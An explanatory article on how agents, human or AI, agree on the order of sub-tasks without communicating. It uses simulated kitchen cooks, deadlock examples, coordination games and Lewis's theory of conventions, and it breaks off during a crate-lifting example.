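# Agreeing on the order of sub-tasks without communication

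## What does it mean for a shared task to have several valid orders?

Many tasks that people, robots or computer programs carry out together break down into smaller steps, and usually the task only partly determines their order. Builders must lay a foundation before they raise the walls, but they can wire the kitchen before or after the bathroom. Participants who cannot talk to agree on an order must each choose one alone, and their choices may not fit together even if each is sensible on its own. Researchers in planning, robotics and cognitive science who study this problem use the word *agent* for any participant, human or artificial, that chooses its own actions.

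In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built simulated kitchens inspired by *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare meals together. One recipe is a salad of chopped tomato and chopped lettuce, which the cooks put on a single plate and deliver. Once the cooks have chopped both ingredients, they can combine them and plate the mixture, plate the tomato and add the lettuce, or plate the lettuce and add the tomato. All three orders produce the same salad, but two cooks who pursue different ones can get stuck.

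### Sub-tasks and partial orders

A *sub-task* is one step of the larger task, with a *precondition* that must be true before anyone can start it and a *postcondition* that must be true for it to count as done. In these kitchens, every sub-task has the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Merging a whole tomato with a knife station yields a chopped tomato. Merging the chopped tomato with a plate has the precondition that a chopped tomato exists, and it yields a plate with tomato on it.

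Preconditions require some steps to come before others. A set of such constraints is a *partial order*. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (McDiarmid, Penman and Iliopoulos, 2016) defines it by the usual properties: no step comes before itself, no two steps each come before the other, and if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. The order is partial because some pairs of steps have no constraint between them. In planning research, *Coordinating Agents* (Yadati, Witteveen and Zhang) takes "A before B" to mean that someone must complete A before anyone can start B.

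A *valid order* is a complete sequence of steps that breaks none of the constraints and reaches the goal. For a single partial order, it is easy to produce one by repeatedly doing any step whose prerequisites are complete. This procedure is a problem for a team because it leaves the choice open whenever more than one step is available.

The cooks making the salad have two kinds of choice. The first is the order of the steps. They must chop both the tomato and the lettuce, but they can chop either one first. The second is which route to take, and this affects which steps they do. Combining the two foods off the plate is a step on only one route, and a team that plates the tomato first never does it. A single partial order can represent only the first kind of choice, because it assumes that every step in it will be done. Representing alternative routes requires several partial orders.

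Robot tasks can also have several valid orders. *Fast and Adaptive Multi-agent Planning under Collaborative Temporal Logic Tasks* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for planning the work of service robots in a hospital, where new requests keep arriving. When the method combines the constraints of two requests, it can return several partial orders, any of which would satisfy both. In the paper's worked example, the first two requests yield two partial orders.

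*Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the salad study, describes how software finds the routes in the kitchens. The software searches a graph in which each node is a state of the kitchen's objects and each edge is a permitted action. It works outward from the starting state to the nearest finished dish and keeps every sub-task that lies on a shortest path. All three salad routes take five sub-tasks, so the search keeps the sub-tasks from all of them. Together the routes contain nine different sub-tasks: two for chopping, one for delivery, and two for each way of getting the food onto the plate. A team carries out only the five on the route it takes.

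The two sorts of choice also differ in their lasting effects. If one cook starts with the lettuce when the other would have started with the tomato, the kitchen still looks the same two steps later. But once the foods are combined, no separate tomato remains to plate.

### Counting the salad's orders

*Linear extensions of finite posets* (Chan and Pak, 2023), a survey of the mathematics of valid orders, gives a mechanical rule for counting them. For each step that could come first, one counts the ways to order the remaining steps, then adds up the results. Delivery comes last in every valid order, so it adds no choices.

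On the combine-first route, the cooks can chop either ingredient first. They must then chop the other, combine the two, and plate them, so this route has two valid orders, one for each starting ingredient.

The tomato-first route has 3 orders. If the cooks chop the lettuce first, they must then chop the tomato, plate it and add the lettuce, which gives one order. If they chop the tomato first, they can next either plate it or chop the lettuce, and each choice determines the remaining steps, which gives two more. The lettuce-first route mirrors this one and also has 3 orders, so the salad has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 orders in total.

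| Route | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine first | chop tomato | chop lettuce | combine | plate mixture |
| Combine first | chop lettuce | chop tomato | combine | plate mixture |
| Tomato first | chop tomato | plate tomato | chop lettuce | add lettuce |
| Tomato first | chop tomato | chop lettuce | plate tomato | add lettuce |
| Tomato first | chop lettuce | chop tomato | plate tomato | add lettuce |
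| Lettuce first | chop lettuce | plate lettuce | chop tomato | add tomato |
| Lettuce first | chop lettuce | chop tomato | plate lettuce | add tomato |
| Lettuce first | chop tomato | chop lettuce | plate lettuce | add tomato |

The figure of eight assumes that a cook may plate one ingredient while the other is still whole. Wang and colleagues introduce the three routes with the words "once the tomato and lettuce are chopped", which, read strictly, excludes the two early-plating orders and leaves six. But the rules of the kitchen support eight, because plating a chopped tomato requires only the chopped tomato and a plate. In one scene that Wang and colleagues showed to human observers, a cook moves to put a tomato on the counter. The researchers note that the purpose could be either to plate the chopped tomato or to chop the lettuce, so both sub-tasks must have been available at once.

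The count of eight orders also leaves out who does what. If either cook can do a sub-task alone, or both can share it, the five sub-tasks can be divided in 3⁵ = 243 ways for each order. That makes 1,944 arrangements for the salad, though some are impossible in kitchens where a cook cannot reach everything. Dividing the work is also a coordination problem, but a team can agree completely on who does what and still disagree about whether the tomato goes on the plate first.

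### How the number of orders grows

Eight orders are few enough to write down, but larger tasks quickly have too many to list. If k steps have no constraints among them, any of the k can come first, any of the remaining k − 1 second, and so on, which gives k! orders (k factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k). Five such steps have 120 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

Constraints reduce the number of valid orders, often by a lot. If two cooks each prepare a dish with four steps in a fixed sequence, and neither dish constrains the other, the eight steps have 70 valid orders instead of the 40,320 they would have without any constraints. The formula for two such chains is simple because, as McDiarmid and colleagues explain, the only choice is which positions in the overall sequence go to the first chain. Here the first dish takes four of the eight positions, and there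 are 70 ways to choose them.

The number of valid orders depends on which steps the constraints connect, as well as on how many constraints there are. Adding a constraint to a task reduces the number of valid orders, unless the existing constraints already imply it. But when two different tasks are compared, the one with more constraints can have more valid orders. McDiarmid and colleagues give an example with six steps. Two separate chains of three steps constrain 6 pairs and have 20 valid orders, while a task with one opening step, four middle steps in any order and one closing step constrains 9 pairs and has 24.

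McDiarmid and colleagues prove that the number of valid orders grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, as long as the constraints determine the order of no more than a fixed share of all pairs of steps. That share can be any fraction below one, such as 90%. A long task with fairly strict constraints can therefore have far more valid orders than anyone could list.

Even counting the valid orders of an arbitrary partial order is #P-complete, among the hardest problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of steps. The problem is hard even without long chains of dependence. In *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, Dittmer and Pak (2020) proved Brightwell and Winkler's 1991 conjecture that it stays #P-complete when no chain is longer than two steps, so that every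 step either depends on no other step or has no other step depending on it.

The best general method for counting valid orders exactly comes from Oka (2026), *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$*. Its running time grows roughly as $1.791^n$ for $n$ steps, compared with $2^n$ for the standard method. Approximate counting is much easier, and fast randomised methods exist for it.

The standard method for counting valid orders keeps track of which steps are finished and ignores the sequence in which they were finished. This takes less work than listing every order, since five free steps have 120 orders but only 32 possible sets of finished steps. For an agent in the middle of a task, this idea matters more than the count itself. An agent looking at the kitchen can see what is done and which steps are now open, so it doesn't need a list of complete orders. It has to choose an open step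 that suits whatever the others are about to do.

Designers do not usually write out one full sequence, because steps without a constraint between them can run at the same time. In a hospital simulation with 17 robots, Liu and colleagues report that the team finished in 815 seconds by running most sub-tasks in parallel, against 2,013.5 seconds for the same sub-tasks one after another. Because of the remaining constraints, two robots that reached a ward early had to wait there until a third had completed an earlier sub-task. A planning method assigned the sub-tasks, so no robot had to guess which order the others were following.

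### Acting together without communication

The cooks have no such planner. Wang and colleagues model their situation as a *multi-agent Markov decision process with sub-tasks*. The agents are the cooks, and the state is the position and condition of every cook, ingredient, plate and counter. At each step, every agent chooses an action, all the actions take effect together, and the new state depends only on the old state and those actions. The whole team shares one reward, and each agent tries to maximise the total it expects, with later rewards counting for less. Wang and colleagues add the set of sub-tasks and their partial order to this standard model.

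Cooks move one square at a time on a grid, cannot pass through each other, and carry one object at a time. To pass an object, one cook must put it on a counter for the other to pick up. An episode ends when the cooks deliver the dish or after 100 time steps, and delivering it sooner is better.

The agents avoid many of the usual difficulties of cooperation. They want the same thing because they share the reward, they know the recipe, and they can see the whole kitchen. But they can't see each other's *policies*, the rules by which they turn what they see into action, or anything else going on inside each other. A cook holding a chopped tomato knows that three routes are open but doesn't know which one the other cook has in mind.

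*Without communication* means that the agents exchange no messages before or during the task. They cannot announce a route, ask a question or vote, and no controller sees all their plans and reconciles them. Each agent can still see every movement and every change to an object, and is free to draw conclusions from what it sees.

Agents may also follow a rule that someone gave each of them beforehand. Whether this counts as communication is partly a matter of definition. Yadati and colleagues distinguish three approaches by when agents have to exchange information. In the first, agents make plans, then compare and revise them. In the second, they exchange information while they plan. Both need a channel between the agents. In the third, coordination by design, agents receive extra constraints before planning begins, and each then plans alone. Only the third counts as working without communication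 in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues set a stricter condition in their kitchens, where agents have no prior agreement about who does which sub-task or when. However, two copies of the same program share a way of reasoning without communicating, which gives them an advantage over agents running different programs.

Watching a partner reveals less about what they intend to do than talking to them, because one action can serve several intentions. In six of the salad's eight orders, the cooks chop both ingredients first, and someone who has seen only the chopping cannot tell which of the three routes will follow.

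## When do agents fail because they follow different orders?

Following different orders often does no harm. Two teams searching different parts of a city for casualties can each take the streets in any order without knowing the other's, as long as they don't need the same truck or radio. Steenhuisen and Witteveen (2007), in *Plan Coordination for Durative Tasks*, use this search as an example of a *loosely coupled* task, one whose steps can be divided so that no agent's steps depend on another's. If every possible division leaves one agent waiting for another's result, the task is *moderately coupled*, and one agent's choice of order can stop another's work.

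Even in a moderately coupled task, only some differences matter. Zhang and Wang (2019) give an exact criterion in *From Abstractions to "Natural Languages" for Coordinating Planning Agents*. A joint plan has one part for agent A and one for agent B, and the best joint plans reach the goal in the fewest steps. Suppose there are two best joint plans, and A follows one while B follows the other. If both possible mixtures are also best joint plans, A and B can choose independently. If either is not, they have to coordinate. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the set of best joint plans, two plans $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in $\Pi$ conflict when $\langle \pi_1^A, \pi_2^B \rangle \notin \Pi$ or $\langle \pi_2^A, \pi_1^B \rangle \notin \Pi$.

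In one example, two robots in a ring of three rooms must trade places, but they can't be in the same room or swap rooms directly in a single step. The fastest solution takes two steps, with one robot going straight to its new room while the other goes the long way, through the empty room. The robot with the short trip can move in either step, and its partner doesn't need to know which. But they must agree on who goes the long way. If both do, they collide in the empty room, and if neither does, they block each other.

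The criterion is strict because it counts a mixture that reaches the goal late as a failure and assumes that both robots commit to a complete plan before they move. Cooks who can watch each other and change their plans may recover from some of the conflicts it identifies.

### Circular waiting

In a circular wait, each agent waits for something that only the other can supply. Steenhuisen and Witteveen show that four steps are enough to produce one. Agent 1 must do m1 and m4, and agent 2 must do m2 and m3. Step m1 must come before m2, and m3 must come before m4. In a kitchen, m1 and m3 might be passing an ingredient across a counter, and m2 and m4 might be chopping whatever arrives. Neither constraint concerns two steps of the same agent, so each agent sees two acceptable orders for its own steps, which makes four combinations.

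| Agent 1's order | Agent 2's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| m1, then m4 | m3, then m2 | Works: m1 and m3 at the same time, then m2 and m4 |
| m1, then m4 | m2, then m3 | Works, one step at a time: m1, m2, m3, m4 |
| m4, then m1 | m3, then m2 | Works, one step at a time: m3, m4, m1, m2 |
| m4, then m1 | m2, then m3 | Deadlock |

In the deadlock, agent 1 won't do m1 until it has done m4, which needs m3. Agent 2 won't do m3 until it has done m2, which needs m1. So neither can start. Yet each agent is following its part of a valid order, which is m3, m4, m1, m2 for agent 1 and m1, m2, m3, m4 for agent 2.

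If each agent picks between its two orders by tossing a coin, they deadlock one time in four. Suppose instead that each agent draws one of the whole task's six valid orders at random and follows its own part. Agent 1 does m4 before m1 in only one of the six, and agent 2 does m2 before m3 in only one, so they would deadlock one time in 36. Agents that did whichever of their steps was available would never deadlock here, because m1 and m3 are both available from the start. The deadlock requires agents that settle on an order and stick to it, and Steenhuisen and Witteveen have in mind agents that are unwilling or unable to revise their plans. Adding a constraint before the agents plan would also prevent the deadlock.

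Even when the orders fit together, agent 2 has to find out that m1 is complete before it starts m2. This gets harder in longer sequences, as Ben-Zvi and Moses (2013) describe in *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks*. If three agents must respond to an event in a fixed order, by the time the last one acts, it must know that the second knows that the first knows about the event. Without clocks, only a chain of messages can provide that knowledge. The cooks don't need messages because they can see the whole kitchen. Agents that can't see each other's work may start too early even if they have all chosen the same order.

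Circular waiting can also happen when everyone follows the same rule. In the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, every fork is in use and nobody eats. They avoid this deadlock if one of them follows a different order and picks up the right fork first.

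### Stuck cooks and wasted moves

The simulated cooks can get stuck even though no steps in the salad recipe depend on each other in a circle. Wang and colleagues often saw one cook holding a plate and the other holding lettuce when the next step was to combine them. One cook had to put its object down for the other to pick up, but neither did. This happened with a greedy program, which always chose the sub-task it could finish soonest, and with a program that never revised its initial guess about who would do what. Two such cooks can agree on the sub-task and still fail because they don't agree on the order of the smaller actions within it.

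A disagreement about the route can do more lasting damage. Suppose one cook puts the tomato on a plate while the other puts the lettuce on a second plate. Each step is part of a valid route, but the salad has to go on a single plate, and none of the interactions that Wang and colleagues list removes food from a plate.

Cooks on different routes can also waste work without getting stuck, because a step on one cook's route may be useless on the partner's. But matching orders can also lead to duplicated work. Two cooks who both plan to chop the tomato first will both reach for it. If one had planned to start with the lettuce, they would have divided the chopping without trying.

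Software teams have similar problems. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, 2026) gave teams of up to five AI agents sets of 20 programming sub-tasks and let the agents choose which to do. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's work. They also replaced files teammates had already written, and started on functions that relied on others not yet written. The agents could message each other throughout, so being able to communicate doesn't by itself prevent these problems.

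Sometimes agents keep acting without making progress. Wang and colleagues call any action that undoes the one before it a *shuffle*, such as stepping left and then right, or picking an object up and putting it back down. In their example, two cooks who need to pass each other both step to one side, then both step back, over and over, without ever getting past. Computer scientists call this a *livelock*, and *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) warns that it can happen when agents each revise their own plans with no rule about who goes first.

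Shuffles are a useful warning sign. Pairs of greedy cooks averaged about 17 per run, against about one for the best program. But shuffles don't show what the agents disagree about. Two cooks dodging each other in a narrow gap may agree completely about the recipe. Wang and colleagues also programmed any cook with no available sub-task to move at random, because the weaker programs otherwise often blocked each other. Random moves sometimes cancel out, so some shuffles happen by chance.

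### Why the divided kitchen is harder

The layout of the kitchen affects whether a cook can recover from a mismatch. Wang and colleagues used three layouts that differ only in where the counters stand. Cooks can walk freely between the two sides of the open kitchen, but in the partly divided one they must pass through a narrow gap. In the fully divided kitchen, a counter runs all the way across, so each cook must stay in one half.

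In the open kitchen, a cook can reach everything. If the partner follows a different order, the cook can often carry on alone, so the mismatch mainly causes delay. Making the salad is loosely coupled here by Steenhuisen and Witteveen's definition, because a single cook could be assigned every step.

No such division exists in the fully divided kitchen, where neither cook can do every step. Suppose one cook has plated the tomato and is waiting for lettuce to add to it. The other has chopped the lettuce but wants to combine the foods before plating them, so is waiting for a loose tomato to come across the counter. Neither can finish alone, and each is waiting for something the other won't supply. This is why Wang and colleagues say the cooks must converge on the same order.

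Agents fail this way only when the task has more than one valid order and each agent depends on the other to finish. The simplest recipe in the experiments, a chopped tomato on a plate, has only one valid order, so cooks in the divided kitchen cannot follow different orders.

Both the greedy program and the one with fixed guesses had trouble making the salad in the divided kitchen. The greedy program's trouble is weak evidence of an ordering problem, because it couldn't represent two cooks sharing a sub-task and so couldn't plan to pass objects across the counter. The program with fixed guesses could represent sharing, so its trouble is better evidence. These results help explain how the failure works, but they don't measure what AI agents can do now. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues report in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) that agents built on language models achieve the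 best results so far with unfamiliar partners on Overcooked V2, a later cooking benchmark.

### A failure among agents that want the same thing

The cooks all want the salad, so nobody gains from a deadlock. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure *miscoordination*, in which agents with a clear common goal fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. They distinguish it from *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from *collusion*, in which agents cooperate where they should be competing, as when sellers fix prices. The goal has to be identical. Two agents who each want to win the same prize don't have a common goal, because only one can win it.

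Rewards and penalties can help with a conflict, but the cooks already want the right outcome. If they could talk, one could announce an order and the other could follow it. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences have no reason to lie about their plans or to depart from what the leader announces. Without communication, each cook has to guess which order the other will follow.

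An ordering mismatch is a case of what Hammond and colleagues call *incompatible strategies*, in which agents that perform well alone choose approaches that clash. To demonstrate this, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian drivers do. Either rule works if both drivers follow it, but when the two models shared a simulated road, they failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

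### How to test whether the order is to blame

An ordering mismatch can look like poor skill or a bad division of labour, because in all three cases an observer may see cooks standing idle or repeating their actions. To tell them apart, an experimenter can log which sub-task each agent is pursuing at every moment and use the log to work out the order each one has in mind. The experimenter then runs the task again with the same agents, layout and division of labour, but makes everyone follow one joint order. If the failure disappears, the agents had the skills they needed and the division of labour was workable, so the mismatch is the likely cause.

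Trying each agent's order in turn is more informative. Suppose a team failed when one cook was plating the tomato first while the other was trying to combine the foods first. If the team succeeds when both plate the tomato first, and also when both combine first, each order was sound and the team failed because the cooks mixed them. This test applies Zhang and Wang's criterion as an experiment. If the team fails even when everyone follows the same cook's order, that cook's plan may be at fault.

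A faulty plan can produce the same symptoms as a mismatch between agents' orders. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) describes AI agents that had to build a program to run on a simulated computer. Their plan didn't specify that the build settings depended on the simulated computer's memory layout. One agent therefore set up the build without that information, while another kept rebuilding and testing, waiting for a version that would work. The agents deadlocked and repeated a lot of work because the plan lacked this dependency, not because they had chosen incompatible valid orders.

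Before imposing an order, researchers can give the whole job to one agent to check whether a lack of skill caused the failure. In *CooperBench* (2026), by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, pairs of AI coding agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the same software, with each agent adding one feature. The pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. So the agents often had the skill, but this comparison can't show whether order, overlapping edits or poor communication caused the pairs' failures.

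Researchers can also compare how a program performs in *self-play*, where it works with a copy of itself, and in *cross-play*, where it works with a separately produced partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) treats a drop in performance from self-play to cross-play as a sign that separately produced strategies are incompatible. The drop doesn't show whether they are incompatible because of the order of steps or for another reason.

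Researchers can test whether the division of labour causes failures by assigning the sub-tasks in advance. When Mieczkowski and colleagues did this, the overwriting and premature starts went away, and the median number of failed software tests was 4, compared with 19 for teams whose agents chose their own work. This suggests that much of the trouble came from how the agents divided the work, but it isn't conclusive, because assigning the steps can also make it clearer when to start each one.

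The imposed order should still let agents work at the same time wherever they did before, or the test may hide a different fault. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) finds that running coding sub-tasks strictly one after another produced no errors. Letting agents work at the same time, while respecting the plan's task order, took about 40% less time but led to errors because the plan had missed some dependencies. Imposing a strict sequence would have hidden those omissions, and someone might have blamed the errors on mismatched orders instead.

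*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) comes close to running the full test. It had language models play the dining philosophers, all acting at once and without messages. Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes, a figure that includes any episodes in which they ran out of time. When even-numbered philosophers were told to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, none of 20 episodes deadlocked, so the same model could do the task once the orders were compatible. Compatible orders weren't the only solution, though, because telling the philosophers to wait a turn or two at random before reaching for a fork also brought the deadlocks down to zero.

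## Why can rational agents fail to agree on an order?

Agents who know the recipe, want the same salad and reason without error can still choose different orders. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains why. In the fully divided kitchen, neither cook can finish alone. Suppose each cook picks one of the three routes before starting and sticks to it. A finished salad is worth 1 to each cook and a failure is worth 0. In each cell below, cook A's payoff comes first.

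| A's route (down), B's route (across) | Combine first | Tomato first | Lettuce first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine first | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Tomato first | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Lettuce first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis draws the same table in *Convention* (1969) for two people who want to meet and can go to any of three places. Each of the three matches is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. For example, if both cooks plate the tomato first, a cook who switched alone would lose the salad. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one match to another. Each cook should pick whatever the partner will pick, but the partner is trying to work out the same thing.

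If both cooks choose at random, three of the nine equally likely combinations match, so they succeed one time in three. More generally, if A picks route $i$ with probability $p_i$ and B independently picks it with probability $q_i$, the chance of a match is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i.$$

Suppose each cook picks a favourite route 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. If the cooks have the same favourite, they match 44% of the time. If their favourites differ, they match only 28% of the time, which is worse than if they chose a route at random. The formula also applies if each cook picks one of the salad's eight orders at random, rather than a route. The three routes contain two, three and three of these orders, so the cooks end up on the same route about 34% of the time.

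If cook B chooses completely at random, the chance of a match is one in three whatever cook A does. A therefore has no reason to stop choosing at random either, so both cooks choosing at random is also an equilibrium, though a poor one.

This is a *coordination game*, one in which players do well by making matching choices and more than one match is stable. Matching choices can be different actions. Lewis gives the example of a phone call that gets cut off, where one person should call back while the other waits. Their best choices differ when described as "call" and "wait", but are the same when described as "call if you made the original call". Similarly, two cooks on the same route do different steps, and their choices match if those steps fit together.

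### When one order is better

The problem remains even when one order is better. If we ignore the combine-first route, and the layout makes plating the tomato first quicker, that order might be worth 10 to each cook and plating the lettuce first 8. Game theorists call this a *Hi-Lo game*.

| A's route (down), B's route (across) | Tomato first | Lettuce first |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato first | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
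| Lettuce first | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Both matches are still equilibria. A cook whose partner will plate the lettuce first gets 8 by going along and nothing by insisting on the better route.

There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both cooks choose at random with particular probabilities. A cook will only randomise if both routes offer the same expected payoff. If the partner plates the tomato first with probability $q$, this requires $10q = 8(1-q)$, so $q = 4/9$. Each cook then expects $10 \times 4/9$, or about 4.4, which is less than they would get by tossing fair coins (4.5). Oddly, they pick the better route less than half the time. The effect is stronger when the ratio between the payoffs is larger. With payoffs of 2 and 1, as *Team Reasoning* points out, players choose the better option only one time in three.

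Real cooks probably wouldn't stay in the mixed equilibrium, because a cook who thought the partner even slightly more likely than 4/9 to plate the tomato first should always plate it first too. But the cook doesn't know whether the partner is that likely to do it. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, describe the reasoning as a vicious circle. I have a reason to choose the better option only if I expect you to choose it, and you have a reason to choose it only if you expect me to. Knowing that we are both rational doesn't help, because it is also rational to plate the lettuce first if you expect your partner to.

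It also wouldn't help if the cooks cared more about each other. Their payoffs are already equal in each cell, so giving weight to the other's payoff doesn't change the table.

Gold and Colman cite experiments in which virtually everyone playing this game chose the better option. But theorists disagree about why this choice is rational, and the answer matters to anyone designing agents that are supposed to reach it by reasoning.

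### Ways to choose between equilibria

The simplest proposal is *payoff dominance*, the principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added it to the usual assumptions about rationality in 1988. It gives the right answer in the Hi-Lo game, but only by assuming what needed explaining, and Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary fix.

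Harsanyi later gave up the principle because of an argument by Robert Aumann about games in which the best outcome is risky. Aumann's example is a version of the *Stag Hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The same payoffs fit a kitchen in which each cook can either start a dish that needs both of them or make a simpler dish alone.

| A's choice (down), B's choice (across) | Shared dish | Solo dish |
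|---|---|---|
| Shared dish | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Solo dish | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the cooks could talk and both promised to make the shared dish. Aumann argues that such promises would carry no information, because a cook who secretly meant to work alone would still want the partner to start the shared dish. The cook working alone gets 8 if the partner does so and 7 otherwise, perhaps because the knife is free. So even an agreement might not bring about the best outcome. This objection doesn't apply to the Hi-Lo game, where a cook who means to plate the lettuce first wants the partner to do the same and has no reason to mislead them.

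Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, *risk dominance*, selects the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In symmetric games with two options, this is the option that does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. The solo dish averages 7.5 against such a partner and the shared dish 4.5. Starting the shared dish is worthwhile only if a cook is more than 7/8 sure that the partner will join in. In the Hi-Lo game, risk dominance and payoff dominance both select the tomato-first route. In the Stag Hunt they disagree, and following risk dominance leaves both cooks with 7 when they could have had 9. Gold and Colman note that game theorists have proposed many such criteria but have no accepted principles for choosing between them. Two agents could therefore fail to coordinate because they use different criteria.

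Risk matters more as the team grows. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, considers a Stag Hunt in which a player who joins the group effort gets 2 if everyone else joins and 0 otherwise, while a player who works alone always gets 1. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will join is above one half. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that they all join is 53% with six others and 48% with seven, so joining is worthwhile with six but not with seven. Crawford reports that most people take the risk in small groups but not in large ones. In the experiments he analyses, groups that played such games repeatedly usually settled on an equilibrium, but which one depended on group size and the rules.

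Gold and Colman call it fallacious to argue that a cook who knows nothing about the partner should treat both routes as equally likely. On that assumption, the better route in the Hi-Lo game is worth 5 on average and the other 4, so the cook should take the better one. But the partner can reason in the same way and would then choose the better route for certain, which contradicts the assumption. A cook could still reason like this and do well, and some psychologists think people do something similar, but it means treating a rational partner's choice as random.

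In *team reasoning*, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, each player asks "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" The players look for the combination of choices that is best for the group, and if there is only one, each does their part. In the Hi-Lo game, both cooks plate the tomato first. This avoids the vicious circle because neither cook starts from a guess about what the other will do.

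The usual objection is that the theory doesn't show why a rational individual should think as a member of the team. Bacharach regards doing so as a psychological matter, a way of seeing the situation that people either have or don't. Sugden regards it as a choice that rationality doesn't require. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone will find an argument for it from rationality alone and suggest looking to morality instead. Sugden's later version also allows the worse match as a solution, as long as both players do better than they could guarantee themselves alone, so it no longer singles out the better route.

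A more serious limitation for the salad is that team reasoning picks out an order only if one order is best. The salad has three equally good orders, so a cook who asks "What should we do?" gets three answers. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) makes the general point that when several joint plans are equally good for the group, even players who all want what is best for the group can each do their part of a different plan. A feature that makes one plan stand out would help, and people are often good at finding such *focal points*, but the players then need a reason to expect each other to use it.

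It isn't always clear whether such a reason comes from rationality or from shared habit. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) tries to list the principles that rational players could use in games like these without any prior understanding, and concludes that it is very hard to distinguish such principles from conventions.

### When each agent prefers a different order

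Now suppose each cook prefers a different order, perhaps because each route makes one of them walk more. Wang and colleagues' cooks share a single reward, so they can't disagree this way, but people and robots working for different owners can.

| A's route (down), B's route (across) | Tomato first | Lettuce first |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato first | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Lettuce first | 0, 0 | 8, 10 |

This is a version of the *battle of the sexes*, a standard game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The players' interests conflict slightly, so game theorists sometimes call it an *impure* coordination game (Sontuoso and Bhatia, 2020, *A Notion of Prominence for Games with Natural-Language Labels*). Both matches are still equilibria, and both cooks much prefer either to failing. But they can't use payoff dominance to choose between the matches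 because neither is best for both cooks, and a team that adds up the payoffs gets 18 either way.

Willingness to give way doesn't solve the problem, because the cooks fail if both give way, just as they do if both insist on their own favourite. In the mixed equilibrium, each cook picks their own favourite with probability 5/9, and they match 49% of the time. Each again expects a payoff of about 4.4, well below the 8 that a cook gets by matching on the other's favourite.

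### Conventions

Cooks who have worked in the same restaurant for years don't go through any of this reasoning. They plate the tomato first because that is how everyone there does it. Lewis's account of such practices still dominates the philosophy of the subject, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). He defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation, when the following conditions hold and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

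- Everyone follows the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do.
- There is an alternative, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed that instead.

Lewis later relaxes "everyone" to "almost everyone", so a few careless cooks don't abolish the convention.

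Plating the tomato first can meet all these conditions. Chopping the tomato before plating it can't be a convention, because the recipe allows no other order. A cook in an open kitchen who always starts with the tomato out of habit and finishes the salad alone isn't following a convention either, because what anyone else does makes no difference to that cook. A robot that plates the tomato first only because it is programmed to has no expectations about its partner, so it isn't following a convention in Lewis's sense, although two such robots will still work together well.

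A convention can persist even when a better one is available. If everyone in the restaurant plates the lettuce first, for a payoff of 8, each cook still prefers to do the same, because anyone who tries the better order alone gets nothing.

Conventions don't require an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces this idea to David Hume, whose example was two men who row a boat in a common rhythm without promising each other anything. But *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* points out that Lewis was mainly concerned with how existing conventions persist. People follow a convention because they expect others to, and by following it they confirm what the others expected. Two cooks who have never met have no such expectations to rely on, unless they come from places with the same convention. If their conventions differ, they may confidently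 choose different orders.

### Three crates and no shared names

Agents without a convention may be able to build one if they can try more than once. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyses this for players who have identical preferences but don't know how their partner will choose between equally good options. It includes cases where the players have no common names for the options.

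Suppose two robots must lift a crate together and can choose from three identical crates. They approach from opposite sides, so one robot's left is the other's right, and they have no shared numbering of the crates. If both called the same crate "number one" and knew it, a rule such as "take number one" would work immediately. In each round, the robots each go to a crate at the same time. If they meet, they lift it; otherwise, each sees where the other went, and they try again.

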